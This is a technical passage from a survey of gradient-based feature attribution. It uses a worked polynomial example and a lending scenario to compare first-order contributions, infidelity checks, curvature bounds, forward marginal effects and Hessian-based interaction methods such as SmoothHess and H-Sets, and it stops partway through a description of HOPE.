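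To avoid retraining, the developers are considering target encoding, which replaces each category with its average outcome. This would give the model an ordinary numerical feature, but the model would have to use that encoding from the start. Their experiments cover only two-class classification, although they expect regression and multi-class models to need only minor changes. In a speed test with 16 features, T-Explainer took about as long as KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that only queries the model, and SHAP's optimised version was faster than both.

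Independent benchmarks still concentrate on the older methods. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tests LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which removes or replaces one feature at a time. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compares a new gradient method with SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input and LIME. The correct attributions in Katakam's three synthetic tasks can be derived for each case, so the tasks test accuracy directly. Running T-Explainer on them, once with slopes alone and once with slopes multiplied by differences from a baseline, would show how much the missing displacement matters in practice.

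## Measuring the error of the linear approximation

Real models, unlike Katakam's synthetic tasks, have no correct attributions to compare with, but an analyst can still measure how well the linear approximation fits. The table lists four checks in order of increasing computation, with their results for the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x1² + 2·x1·x2. The slopes are calculated at the input (2, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0).

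| Check | Typical cost | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Total gap | One query, at the baseline | Contributions add up to 22, actual difference is 14 |
| Fit on nearby inputs | About 50 queries | With noise of 0.1, a typical error of 2.7% of the score change |
| Gradient along the line to the baseline | About 10 gradients | Slopes fall from (9, 4) to (3, 0) |
| Curvature bound | An analysis of every layer | Error of at most 8.1 |

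### The total gap

The last step of the first-order procedure compares the summed contributions with the actual difference. The total gap between them, which is 8 in the running example, is the exact error of the linear prediction at the baseline, so a large gap proves that the approximation has failed there.

A gap of zero proves much less, because errors can cancel. Suppose the baseline is (0, 2) instead of (0, 0). The slopes at the input are still 9 and 4, and the differences from the baseline are 2 and −1, so the contributions are 18 and −4, which add up to 14. The score at (0, 2) is 0, so the actual difference is also 14 and the gap is zero. But the linear prediction still counts the squared term as 8 points instead of 4, and it now counts the interaction term as 0 instead of 4. Resetting x1 alone to its baseline value would lower the score by 14 points, although its contribution is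 18.

Srinivas and Fleuret's result implies that the gap is always zero in a ReLU network without biases. Gradient × input adds up to the score for every input, however non-linear the network is. Suppose a lender measures risk by the larger of two debts, which such a network can compute as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2). For debts of 1.01 and 1, gradient × input assigns 1.01 to the first debt and 0 to the second. If the debts are 1 and 1.01 instead, the attributions swap. The total is correct both times, but paying off the larger debt would lower the risk score by only 0.01.

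### Fit on nearby inputs

A more informative check changes the input in many ways and compares the predicted changes in score with the real ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* defines the infidelity of an explanation as

INFD = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where φ is a list of slopes, I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over many such changes. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains, the formula treats the attribution as a prediction of how the score will change. To test contributions instead of slopes, the analyst first divides each one by that feature's difference from the baseline.

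The result depends heavily on the choice of I. For the running example, the error inside the brackets is I1² + 2·I1·I2. With independent normal noise of standard deviation σ, its root-mean-square size is √7·σ². Raising σ from 0.1 to 1 makes this error a hundred times larger, from about 0.026 to about 2.6, while the typical change in the score grows only tenfold, from about 1 to about 10. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for image classifiers, uses 50 normally distributed perturbations per image with a standard deviation of 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about five grey levels out of 255, so the perturbed images used to test the explanation are much closer to the original than most baselines are.

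The infidelity paper also allows I to be the full difference from the baseline, or that difference for only some of the features. With the full difference, infidelity is the square of the total gap. Resetting features separately shows where the gap comes from:

| Features reset to (0, 0) | Predicted drop | Actual drop | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| x2 only | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 22 | 14 | 8 |

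Four points of error come from the curvature in x1, and the other four come from the interaction, since they appear only when both features move. In the example of the two debts, resetting the larger one gives a predicted drop of 1.01 but an actual drop of 0.01, a problem that was not visible in the total gap. Resetting every feature once takes d queries, so for a credit model with 20 features, this check seems to give the most information per query.

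Low infidelity under random noise is weaker evidence that the Taylor expansion at x is accurate. The slopes that minimise infidelity come from a least-squares fit to the noisy samples, which C-LIME also computes. An explanation can therefore score well because it describes a smoothed version of the model, even if the expansion is poor.

### The gradient along the line

An analyst who can compute gradients can inspect them at about ten points between the baseline and the input. In the running example, the point a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input is (2t, t), and the gradient there is (3 + 6t, 4t). Multiplying by the displacement (2, 1) gives the rate at which the score rises along the line, 6 + 16t. This rate grows from 6 at the baseline to 22 at the input. Its average is 14, which is the actual difference in score, but gradient × input uses the final rate of 22 for the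 whole line. (Integrated gradients, which a later section covers, uses the average.)

Without access to gradients, the analyst can query the score at the same points and check whether it follows a straight line. This shows whether the total is reliable but not which feature causes the error. Identifying the feature would require estimating every slope, which takes 2d queries at each point with centred differences, where d is the number of features.

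Neither version works for the two debts. Shrinking both in proportion never changes which one is larger, so the gradient is (1, 0) all along the line to zero. The problem appears only when the debts change separately.

### Bounding the curvature

The other checks test particular points. A curvature bound covers every point within a given distance, including those the analyst never queried. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds M in absolute value anywhere on the segment between x and b, the error of the linear prediction is at most

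½ · M · ‖x − b‖².

The running example has a constant Hessian with rows (2, 2) and (2, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1 + √5 ≈ 3.24 and 1 − √5 ≈ −1.24, so M = 1 + √5. The squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5, and the bound is about 8.1, just above the actual error of 8. The bound is this tight only because the displacement (2, 1) is nearly in the direction of greatest curvature. The baseline (0, 2) is just as far from the input, so its bound is also about 8.1, but its error is zero.

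For a real network, the hard part is finding M. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derived bounds on the Hessian that hold for every input, for a single output of a network in which each layer feeds only the next. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to networks with several outputs and to other designs, such as those with connections that skip over layers. They compute the bound one layer at a time. If a function h first applies g and then f, their rule is

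L(∇h) ≤ L(∇g)·L(f) + L(∇f)·L(g)²,

where L(f) is the fastest rate at which f can change and L(∇f) is the fastest rate at which its derivative can change. Each application combines the worst cases of two parts of the network, even if no input produces both. The bound can therefore become far too large in a deep network.

There are two ways to tighten the bound. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the limits on each unit need to hold only for values the unit can receive from the inputs under study. Entesari and colleagues also define an anchored constant, which compares the gradient at x with gradients elsewhere instead of comparing gradients at every pair of points. This suits attribution because the expansion point is fixed.

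Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, add a Hessian term to the linear approximation, which leaves an error of at most K·‖x − b‖³/6, where K bounds how fast the Hessian can change. They prove conditions under which each extra order tightens their upper bound on the score. This improvement is certain only within a limited distance, so they calculate all three bounds and keep the tightest. They aim to verify that small changes to an input cannot cause a dangerous output. Attribution usually involves much larger distances, where the highest-order bound may well be the loosest.

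These bounds also require smooth activation functions, which rules out ordinary ReLU networks. The small ReLU network from the section on first-order contributions has a Hessian of zero at (2, 1), but its linear prediction is still off by 2 points at a baseline of (0, 0). The error comes entirely from the abrupt change in the network's slope between (2, 1) and the baseline.

### Saturation

The logistic function, f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns log-odds into a probability. It equals 0.5 at x = 0 and about 0.998 at x = 6, an increase of about 0.498. But the derivative at x = 6 is about 0.0025, and multiplying it by 6 gives a contribution of about 0.015, so the first-order method misses 97% of the change. Expanding at the baseline, x = 0, where the derivative is 0.25, gives an estimated increase of 1.5 and therefore a probability of 2.

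This failure shows up in the total gap but not in samples close to the input, where the score barely changes and so the linear fit looks excellent. A step of 0.1 from x = 6 changes the score by about 0.0002, and the linear approximation predicts that change with an error of only about 0.00001.

The curvature bound is valid but too loose to be useful. The second derivative of the logistic function never exceeds about 0.096 in absolute value, which gives an error of at most 1.73, more than the whole range of a probability. The anchored constant at 6 is about 0.042, which lowers the bound to 0.76, compared with an actual error of 0.48.

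*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) repeats a standard example with a ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, gradient × input attributes nothing to the only feature, although that feature raised the score from 0 to 1. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* connects this saturation with the bias part of the network. In the example, the ReLU is off at x = 2, so the score of 1 comes entirely from the constant, which gradient × input leaves out.

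Explaining the log-odds solves the problem for the logistic function, because the log-odds equal x and the contribution is exactly 6. But hidden units can also saturate, and changing the output score does not correct that.

### Steep thresholds

A model can be nearly flat on both sides of a narrow region where its score jumps. Suppose a lender's model behaves like a logistic function with a threshold at 0.5, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5))), and the baseline is 0.

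| Input | Score | Derivative | Contribution | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.881 | 10.5 | 5.46 | 0.881 |
| 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.0045 | 0.003 | 1.000 |

The two applicants have similar inputs and scores, but one contribution is about 2,000 times the other. The first applicant's contribution is six times too large, and the second's is almost zero. A curvature bound is useless here because M is about 962, which makes the error bound for the first applicant about 130. Adding Taylor terms may not help either, because the series can diverge, as the next section explains.

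A crease in a ReLU network is milder because the score doesn't jump there. The gradient does, so two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of a crease can receive quite different contributions, each correct for the linear piece in which that applicant falls.

### How quickly gradients change in deep networks

A deep network can have a great many creases. To study how this affects gradients before training, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built ReLU networks with random weights, one input and 200 units per hidden layer. They plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

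They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls to 1/2ᴸ after L layers, which is about 0.001 for ten layers. In residual networks, where connections skip over layers, the correlation falls much more slowly with batch normalisation, roughly in proportion to 1/√L. The proof assumes that each input activates half the units in every layer and that any two inputs both activate the same quarter of the layer's units.

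This result is often relevant to saliency maps, but it applies only to untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the problem to shrink during training but left open whether it does.

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured this error in trained image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They changed each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs along 2,048 random directions by increasing amounts and compared the embedding's actual movement with the movement that the derivatives predict. They recorded the smallest change at which the predicted movement was off by more than 10%, either in average squared length or in direction, measured by the cosine.

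Across the seven main encoders, the median change at which the approximation failed ranged from 0.05 grey levels per pixel for CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, to 0.31 for DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. For comparison, rounding an image to whole grey levels introduces an error of about 0.29. The approximation failed at even smaller changes in the direction to which the encoder was most sensitive. A change of about one grey level in that direction moved the embedding less than a fifth as far as predicted.

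Random noise is an unusual way to change a photograph, so Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested three of the encoders with changes limited to coarse or fine patterns. The linear prediction still held only up to median distances between 0.07 and 0.40 grey levels. A black baseline differs from a mid-grey image by about 128 grey levels, which is hundreds of times further.

Their comparison of trained and untrained networks complicates the older account:

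| Network | Reach before training (grey levels) | Reach after training (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ViT-S/16 | 6.9 | 0.16 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 13.2 | 0.12 |

Training shortened the reach of the linear approximation in all three. In another experiment, with residual networks of 8 to 218 layers on small images, the reach was inversely proportional to depth before training but nearly the same at every depth afterward. The experiments don't measure the correlation that Balduzzi and colleagues calculated, so they don't contradict the theorem. But they suggest that depth is a poor guide to how far one can trust the gradient of a trained network.

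The linear approximation might be more accurate for a class score than for the embedding beneath it. Szymkowiak and colleagues provide some evidence on this from ODIN, a method that detects unfamiliar images by nudging each pixel in the direction of the gradient's sign. They measured the change in the logarithm of the largest class probability, after flattening the probabilities as ODIN does. With a nudge of 0.357 grey levels, the median change was 31% to 64% of the first-order prediction, depending on the classifier and the set of images. The change had the predicted sign in at least 97.8% of images. For this very small nudge, the gradient therefore predicted the direction of the change well but its size poorly, and contributions depend on the size.

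The linear approximation may hold over larger distances in smaller networks. *Neural Expansion* (2026) tested a fully connected network on 50 handwritten digits and measured how far the input could move before the cosine between actual and predicted output fell below 0.95. The distance was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these distances correspond to roughly 4 and 11 grey levels per pixel. This test is easier than the one for the image encoders because a cosine ignores errors in the size of the change. Szymkowiak and colleagues write that the approximation's range has yet to be measured in other kinds of models, which include the tabular models that lenders use.

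### Forward differences instead of derivatives

*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck et al.) recommends abandoning derivatives altogether for explaining non-linear models. It points out that interpreting a derivative requires a step size, even though computing one does not. A user who reads a slope of 9 as "one more unit adds 9 points" has chosen a step of 1 and assumed that the model is linear over that step. In one of the paper's illustrations, the resulting error is almost as large as the actual change in the prediction.

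Their replacement, already mentioned for decision trees, is the forward marginal effect, f(x + h) − f(x), for a chosen step h. It gives the exact change in the prediction for any model, but only between the two endpoints. A user could still wrongly assume that half the step would produce half the effect.

Scholbeck and colleagues therefore report a non-linearity measure (NLM) along with the effect. Let f(t) be the score after a fraction t of the change, s(t) the straight line joining the scores at the two ends, and f̄ the average score along the way. Then

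NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ (f(t) − s(t))² dt / ∫₀¹ (f(t) − f̄)² dt.

This is the R² of ordinary regression, applied to a continuous line instead of data points. A value of 1 means the score follows the straight line exactly. At 0, the line fits no better than a constant equal to the average score, and below 0 it fits worse.

In the running example, the score along the path from the baseline to the input is f(t) = 6t + 8t², and the straight line is s(t) = 14t. The squared deviation of the score from the line averages 64/30 ≈ 2.13. Its squared deviation from the mean score averages about 16.69, so the measure is 1 − 2.13/16.69 ≈ 0.87. For the logistic function between 0 and 6, the measure is about −0.22, because the score rises early and then stays flat.

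The NLM is 0.87 even though the linear prediction is 22 for a difference of 14, because the two use different lines. The NLM uses the straight line s(t), which passes through both endpoints by construction, whereas gradient × input extends the slope at one end. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest that users could search for the largest step with an NLM of at least 0.9. In the running example, that step goes 92% of the way from the input to the baseline, and the gradient still overstates the change in score there by half. A high NLM therefore supports interpreting a forward effect proportionally, but it does not show that the derivative predicts the change accurately.

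In an example with Boston house prices, the average predicted effect of one extra room per dwelling was about $5,430. In one group of 113 districts, it was about $6,790, with an average NLM of 0.93, so it is reasonable to say that half a room adds roughly half as much there.

Forward effects can be unreliable when a large step leaves the region covered by the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on a quadratic curve between −5 and 5. Steps of 1 from points above 4 ended outside that range and produced irregular effects. *fmeffects* adds that when several features change, the NLM assumes they all change in the same proportion. An applicant who first pays off a debt and later gets a raise follows a different path, along which the prediction may change much less linearly.

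Derivatives also have the advantage that their effects add up. For a small enough change in several features, the predicted total change is the sum of the changes predicted for each feature. Forward effects generally lack this property. In the running example, resetting x1 to zero lowers the score by 14 and resetting x2 lowers it by 4, but resetting both lowers it by 14, not 18. An analyst using forward effects as contributions would still have to decide how to divide the interaction between the features.

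A derivative describes the model at the actual input without requiring a second input, which might be unrealistic. Back-propagation computes all d derivatives at once. A lender who wants to tell an applicant what would happen if they repaid €2,000 should report the forward effect. Derivatives are still useful for computing contributions, provided the analyst checks how far from the input the linear approximation is accurate.

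### How far other attributions can differ from a first-order one

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that an attribution method with three popular guarantees stays close to first-order contributions when the model is nearly linear. The first guarantee is completeness for a fixed baseline b. The second is sensitivity, which here means that a feature that never affects the score receives zero. The third is linearity, which means that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their separate attributions.

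Their proof starts with a model that uses only feature i. Sensitivity gives every other feature zero, so completeness gives feature i the whole difference between the scores at xᵢ and bᵢ. By linearity, a model of the form w·x + c must then give each feature wᵢ·(xᵢ − bᵢ). Any twice-differentiable model f is the sum of its first-order Taylor polynomial at some point a, which has this form, and a remainder R. Applying linearity once more gives

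φ(x, f) = ∇f(a) ⊙ (x − b) + φ(x, R),

where φ(x, f) is the list of attributions and ⊙ multiplies the two lists feature by feature. If a is the input and b is zero, the first term is gradient × input.

To limit the second term, they make further assumptions. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, and M is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian anywhere in that range. The attribution must also be stable with respect to the model, so that if two models' scores never differ by more than δ, their attributions differ in length by at most L·δ. The remainder is at most ½·M times the squared distance from a, and no squared distance in the unit cube exceeds d. Therefore

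‖φ(x, R)‖ ≤ L·d·M/2.

The running example meets these conditions after halving the scale of x1, which makes the input (1, 1). M is then about 9.66. Shapley values, which have all the required properties, give 12 to x1 and 2 to x2, while gradient × input gives 18 and 4. The differences are −6 and −2, which sum to −8 and exactly close the total gap. The vector of differences has length about 6.3. For Shapley values with two features and a fixed baseline, L is 2, so the bound is about 19.3, about three times the actual length.

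The bound gets worse as the number of features grows. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d/2 is 75,264. A small L could offset some of this, but completeness requires L to be at least 2/√d, so the bound is at least √d·M, or about 388·M for such an image. The bound also uses the greatest curvature anywhere in the cube, and most of the cube consists of images that look like static.

The stability assumption also excludes some important methods, such as integrated gradients. For f(x1, x2) = 0.01·sin(1000·(x1 − x2)), with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 10 to x1 and −10 to x2, even though the score always stays within 0.01 of zero. Increasing the frequency can make these attributions arbitrarily large without widening the score's range, so no finite L exists. The formula that splits φ into a first-order term and a remainder still holds for integrated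 gradients on smooth models, but the bound on the remainder doesn't apply.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to ReLU networks by using a series of smoothed networks that approach the original. The attributions converge under mild conditions, but the bound stops being useful. Smoothing a crease over a width w creates a curvature of roughly 1/w, so M grows without limit as w approaches zero.

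They conclude that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive, and that known weaknesses of gradient × input may also affect every method with these properties. This is convincing for models with little curvature, where the contributions from different methods should agree anyway. For a strongly curved model, the remainder can be larger than the first-order term, and the theorem allows a method to divide it among the features in many ways. The formula also holds for any expansion point a. In the running example, the Shapley values of 12 and 2 can be written equally well as a correction to 18 and 4, the contributions computed from the slopes at the input, or to 6 and 0, those computed from the slopes at the baseline.

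## Computing second- and higher-order terms

Second-order terms use the Hessian to account for changes in the slopes between the input and the baseline. Each diagonal entry, ∂²f/∂xᵢ², is a feature's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes as the feature itself changes. Each off-diagonal entry is a pairwise interaction, the rate at which one feature's slope changes as another feature changes. If an extra euro of debt lowers the credit score more for applicants with low incomes, the entry for debt and income is not zero.

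In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x1² + 2·x1·x2, the Hessian has rows (2, 2) and (2, 0) everywhere. At the baseline (0, 0) the slopes are 3 and 0, and the input (2, 1) lies 2 away in x1 and 1 away in x2. The terms are:

x1 alone: 3·2 + ½·2·2² = 10

x2 alone: 0·1 + ½·0·1² = 0

x1 and x2 together: 2·2·1 = 4

They add up to 14, the actual difference in score. The last 4 points come from x1 and x2 together, and dividing them between the two takes an extra rule, which the next section discusses.

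The same function expanded at the input gives different terms:

| Expansion point | x1 alone | x2 alone | x1 and x2 together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Input (2, 1) | 14 | 4 | −4 | 14 |

Both rows are exact. Starting from the baseline, raising x1 alone adds 10 points and raising x2 alone adds nothing, so the separate effects fall 4 points short of the total change. Starting from the input, the separate effects are 14 and 4, which exceed the total change by 4 points. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on where the expansion starts, so an analyst who reports an interaction of 4 points needs to state the starting point.

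### Computing the Hessian

Automatic differentiation, the software technique behind back-propagation, can differentiate a gradient just as it differentiates a score. In the running example, the gradient is (3 + 2·x1 + 2·x2, 2·x1). Differentiating its first entry gives the first row of the Hessian, (2, 2), and differentiating its second entry gives the second row, (2, 0). Each row takes another backward pass, so the full matrix takes d passes.

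Often the analyst doesn't need the full Hessian H. For any list v of d numbers, the software can compute the dot product ∇f·v and take its gradient, which equals Hv. Computing this Hessian-vector product takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require storing the d × d matrix. Setting v to 1 for one feature and 0 for the rest returns that feature's row of H, which contains its interactions with every other feature.

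When v is the displacement from the expansion point, half the dot product of v and the Hessian-vector product is the total of the second-order terms. For v = (2, 1), the Hessian-vector product is (6, 4), so the total is ½·(2·6 + 1·4) = 8. Adding the first-order total of 6 at the baseline gives 14. An analyst can therefore check with little computation, even for a large image network, whether a second-order polynomial would reproduce the score, though the total doesn't separate curvature from interactions.

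Random sign vectors give an estimate of the diagonal of H. If each entry of v is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, vᵢ·(Hv)ᵢ averages to the diagonal entry for feature i, because the off-diagonal entries are multiplied by random signs and cancel. In the running example, the products vᵢ·(Hv)ᵢ are (4, 2) for v = (1, 1) and (0, −2) for v = (1, −1). Their average is (2, 0), the correct diagonal. With many features and few draws, the off-diagonal entries cancel only approximately.

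When the model is hidden, each interaction takes four queries:

Hᵢⱼ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ + h·eⱼ) − f(x + h·eᵢ − h·eⱼ) − f(x − h·eᵢ + h·eⱼ) + f(x − h·eᵢ − h·eⱼ)] / 4h².

The mixed difference compares the effect of x2 at a high value of x1 with its effect at a low value. At (2, 1) with h = 0.1, raising x2 from 0.9 to 1.1 adds 0.84 points when x1 is 2.1 (from 14.49 to 15.33) and 0.76 points when x1 is 1.9 (from 12.73 to 13.49). Dividing the difference, 0.08, by 4h² = 0.04 gives the correct entry, 2. The diagonal entries need no queries beyond those for centred slopes, because their formula is [f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2·f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ)]/h².

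Rounding causes larger errors in second derivatives than in slopes, because the formula divides by h² instead of h. If each reported score can be wrong by ε and the fourth derivatives never exceed M, the worst-case error of an off-diagonal entry is ε/h² + M·h²/3. For the earlier interface that rounds to four decimals, with M = 1, the best step is about 0.11 and the error is about 0.008, nearly six times the error of a slope. The interaction term multiplies this entry by the displacements of both features from the baseline. If each displacement is three standard deviations, the term can be wrong by 0.07, which is a large error for a probability.

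### The number of terms

The bigger obstacle is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

| Input | Pairs | Queries, at four per pair | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 features | 190 | 760 | 20 |
| 28 × 28 image | 306,936 | 1.2 million | 784 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 11.3 billion | 45 billion | 150,528 |

For the colour image, storing the Hessian at four bytes per entry would take about 90 gigabytes. Reusing the scores from changing each feature alone reduces the number of new queries to one per pair of features, but the resulting formula lacks the error cancellation that makes centred differences accurate.

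The number of terms grows even faster at higher orders. A polynomial of degree k in d features has (d + k)!/(d!·k!) terms, counting the constant. With 20 features, there are 231 terms at second order, 1,771 at third and 10,626 at fourth. Of those 10,626 terms, 80 involve a single feature and 10,545 are interactions. Even if a lender could compute them all, no applicant could use an explanation with that many terms.

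### Why ReLU networks have a zero Hessian

A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space, so its Hessian is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between regions, where the Hessian doesn't exist. The network can still contain strong interactions between input features.

The lender that measures risk by the larger of two debts, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2), is an example. With debts of 1.01 and 1, the Hessian is zero. But the debts' effects overlap, since the risk is about 1 with either debt alone or with both. Combining the four scores with each debt present or absent gives an interaction of 1.01 − 1.01 − 1 + 0 = −1. This interaction comes entirely from a crease in the function, which the derivatives at the input do not reflect.

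A common remedy is to replace every ReLU in the trained model with softplus, s(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz))/β. Softplus is a rounded version of the ReLU, and a larger β makes the bend sharper. The weights stay the same, but the scores shift slightly.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, smooth the network's output instead of its units. They define a smoothed score at x as the average score over normally distributed noise around x, and use the Hessian of that smoothed score. Averaging the Hessians of noisy copies would not work, because almost every copy falls inside a linear region and has a Hessian of zero. The gradients do differ between regions, however, so the method correlates them with the noise:

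1. Draw n noise vectors δ₁, …, δₙ with standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient of the original network at each x + δⱼ.
3. For features i and k, multiply the noise in feature i by the slope for feature k, average over the copies, and divide by σ².
4. Average the resulting matrix with its transpose to make it symmetric.

If the slope for income tends to be larger in copies where debt is higher, the entry for debt and income is positive. The likelihood-ratio method described earlier does the same thing one order lower, estimating slopes from scores. The average of the gradients from step 2 is SmoothGrad, so the same set of gradients gives both the first- and second-order terms in an expansion of the smoothed network.

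Torop and colleagues argue that smoothing the output gives better control than softplus. To show this, they trained a network on the function K·x1·x2, where K is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants, so the average interaction around the origin is 2.5. SmoothHess returned about 2.5 for every amount of noise except the very smallest. The softplus Hessian almost never did, because rounding each unit separately doesn't weight the four quadrants equally.

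Both methods still depend on how much the analyst smooths. For the two debts, multiplying the smoothed off-diagonal entry by the two displacements from zero gives these interaction terms:

| Smoothing | Debts of 1.01 and 1 | Debts of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | −2.5 | −0.001 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Normal noise, σ = 0.1 | −2.8 | 0 |
| Normal noise, σ = 0.5 | −0.57 | −0.42 |
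| Actual, over the full displacement | −1 | −1 |

The smoothed Hessian measures how close the input is to a crease and how sharply the network bends there. With little smoothing, the first pair of debts seems to interact strongly and the second pair not at all, although the real interaction is −1 for both.

The smoothed expansion works well near the input. Torop and colleagues measured how accurately several expansions predicted the class logit at random points within a given distance of the image. The table shows the mean squared error for a residual network on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs.

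| Expansion | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

The last combination had the lowest error in all 18 settings they tried, across three image datasets. Smoothing the gradient alone cut the error in this table by a factor of 10 to 23, and adding the second-order terms cut it by a further factor of 4 to 13. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, though, a distance of 1 amounts to only about five grey levels per colour value, which is much less than the distance to a black or grey baseline.

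Torop and colleagues also used the expansions to search for small changes that would make the network misclassify an image. Adding SmoothHess made these attacks at least as strong as any other method's in 14 of 15 settings. The exception was the largest change on CIFAR10, where SmoothGrad alone caused every image to be misclassified, while adding SmoothHess left 4.5% correctly classified. They suggest that the network may be so complex over that distance that extra terms make the approximation worse.

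### What researchers do with second derivatives

Because a full Hessian is so large, *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) computes it one row at a time and uses it only to find groups of interacting pixels. A segmentation model first divides the image into regions. In each region, the method starts from the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score, computes that pixel's row of the Hessian, and adds every pixel whose entry exceeds a threshold. It repeats this for the added pixels until the set reaches 2,000 features, and builds five such sets per image.

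Mehrotra and colleagues score each set with gradients averaged along a path from the baseline. They don't use the Hessian for scoring because second derivatives vanish where the model has saturated, which would make important interactions look weak. They also found that softplus produced noisy interaction patterns, so they replaced it with a different smooth function.

The faithfulness test replaced the most important pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings and measured how far accuracy fell. H-Sets had the best average score on all four networks and both image datasets. On ImageNet, it scored 0.34 against 0.13 for integrated gradients with the VGG network, but the gap was smaller with ResNet, at 0.26 against 0.23. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, while integrated gradients took a quarter of a second or less.

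It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the Hessian. Changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 barely affected faithfulness, and sets of 250 features scored slightly higher than sets of 2,000. Choosing the starting pixels at random instead of with integrated gradients lowered the score on every network, which suggests that integrated gradients accounts for a good part of the improvement. A comparison with sets grown from the same starting pixels without second derivatives would show how much the Hessian adds.

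The threshold also accepts only positive entries, so the method would miss overlaps like the one between the two debts. The set scores use absolute values, so they cannot show whether a set raised or lowered the logit. Mehrotra and colleagues state that the scores never add up to more than the difference from the baseline, but the sum of absolute values can exceed that difference when some features raise the logit and others lower it.

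In *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) summarise a model's first and second derivatives over a whole dataset rather than for one prediction. They give each feature four scores: the average size of its slope (impact), the variance of its slope (volatility), the average size of its diagonal Hessian entry (non-linearity), and the sum of the average sizes of its off-diagonal Hessian entries (interaction). For ReLU networks, they replace ReLU with softplus during the analysis.

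One of their experiments shows why a single importance score can mislead. They generated loan data in which the length of an applicant's credit history mattered almost only in combination with the number of recent credit inquiries. The credit history's average SHAP importance was 7.56, similar to that of a feature with a direct effect. When they generated the data again without the inquiries and trained a new model, that importance fell to 0.44. Its impact score also fell, from 7.01 to 0.31, so a gradient alone would have been just as misleading. The interaction score of 2.45 in the first model indicated that the credit history mattered because of its interaction with the inquiries.

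In another test, they used the scores to improve a linear model on synthetic loan data with no simple linear effects. The model initially explained 0.9% of the variance. In a small neural network trained on the same data, the debt-to-income ratio had a high non-linearity score, and loan purpose and recent inquiries had high interaction scores. After they added the square of that ratio and the product of the other two features, the linear model explained 69.7%. The diagnosis was right, but the case was easy because anyone could have tried all ten possible squares and products of the four features in their table of scores.

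The non-linearity score depends on the scale of the features. Najafi and colleagues convert each feature to its rank in the data before computing derivatives, and a model that is linear in income is usually curved in the rank of income. Automatic differentiation takes about d passes to compute either the full Hessian or its diagonal. They describe the diagonal as requiring much less computation, proportional to d instead of d², but those figures describe the number of entries. Volatility requires only gradients and works on a ReLU network without smoothing, which may make it the more practical warning sign.

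All these methods take second derivatives at the data points. Integrated Hessians, covered in a later section, instead averages them along a path. Sarpong and Commey give the condition under which its pairwise terms add up to the difference in score.

### HOPE and higher orders

Differentiating repeatedly with standard software soon becomes impractical, because each round makes the calculation roughly twice as long and multiplies the number of derivatives by d. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, avoid the repetition. HOPE (high-order polynomial expansion) makes a single backward pass, but at each layer it carries the first, second, third and higher derivatives of the output with respect to every unit. For one unit feeding into the next, y = h(g(x)), the second-order rule is

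y″ = g″(x)·h′ + g′(x)²·h″,

and higher orders follow a similar pattern. At the input layer, the method can also combine the results into derivatives that mix several features.

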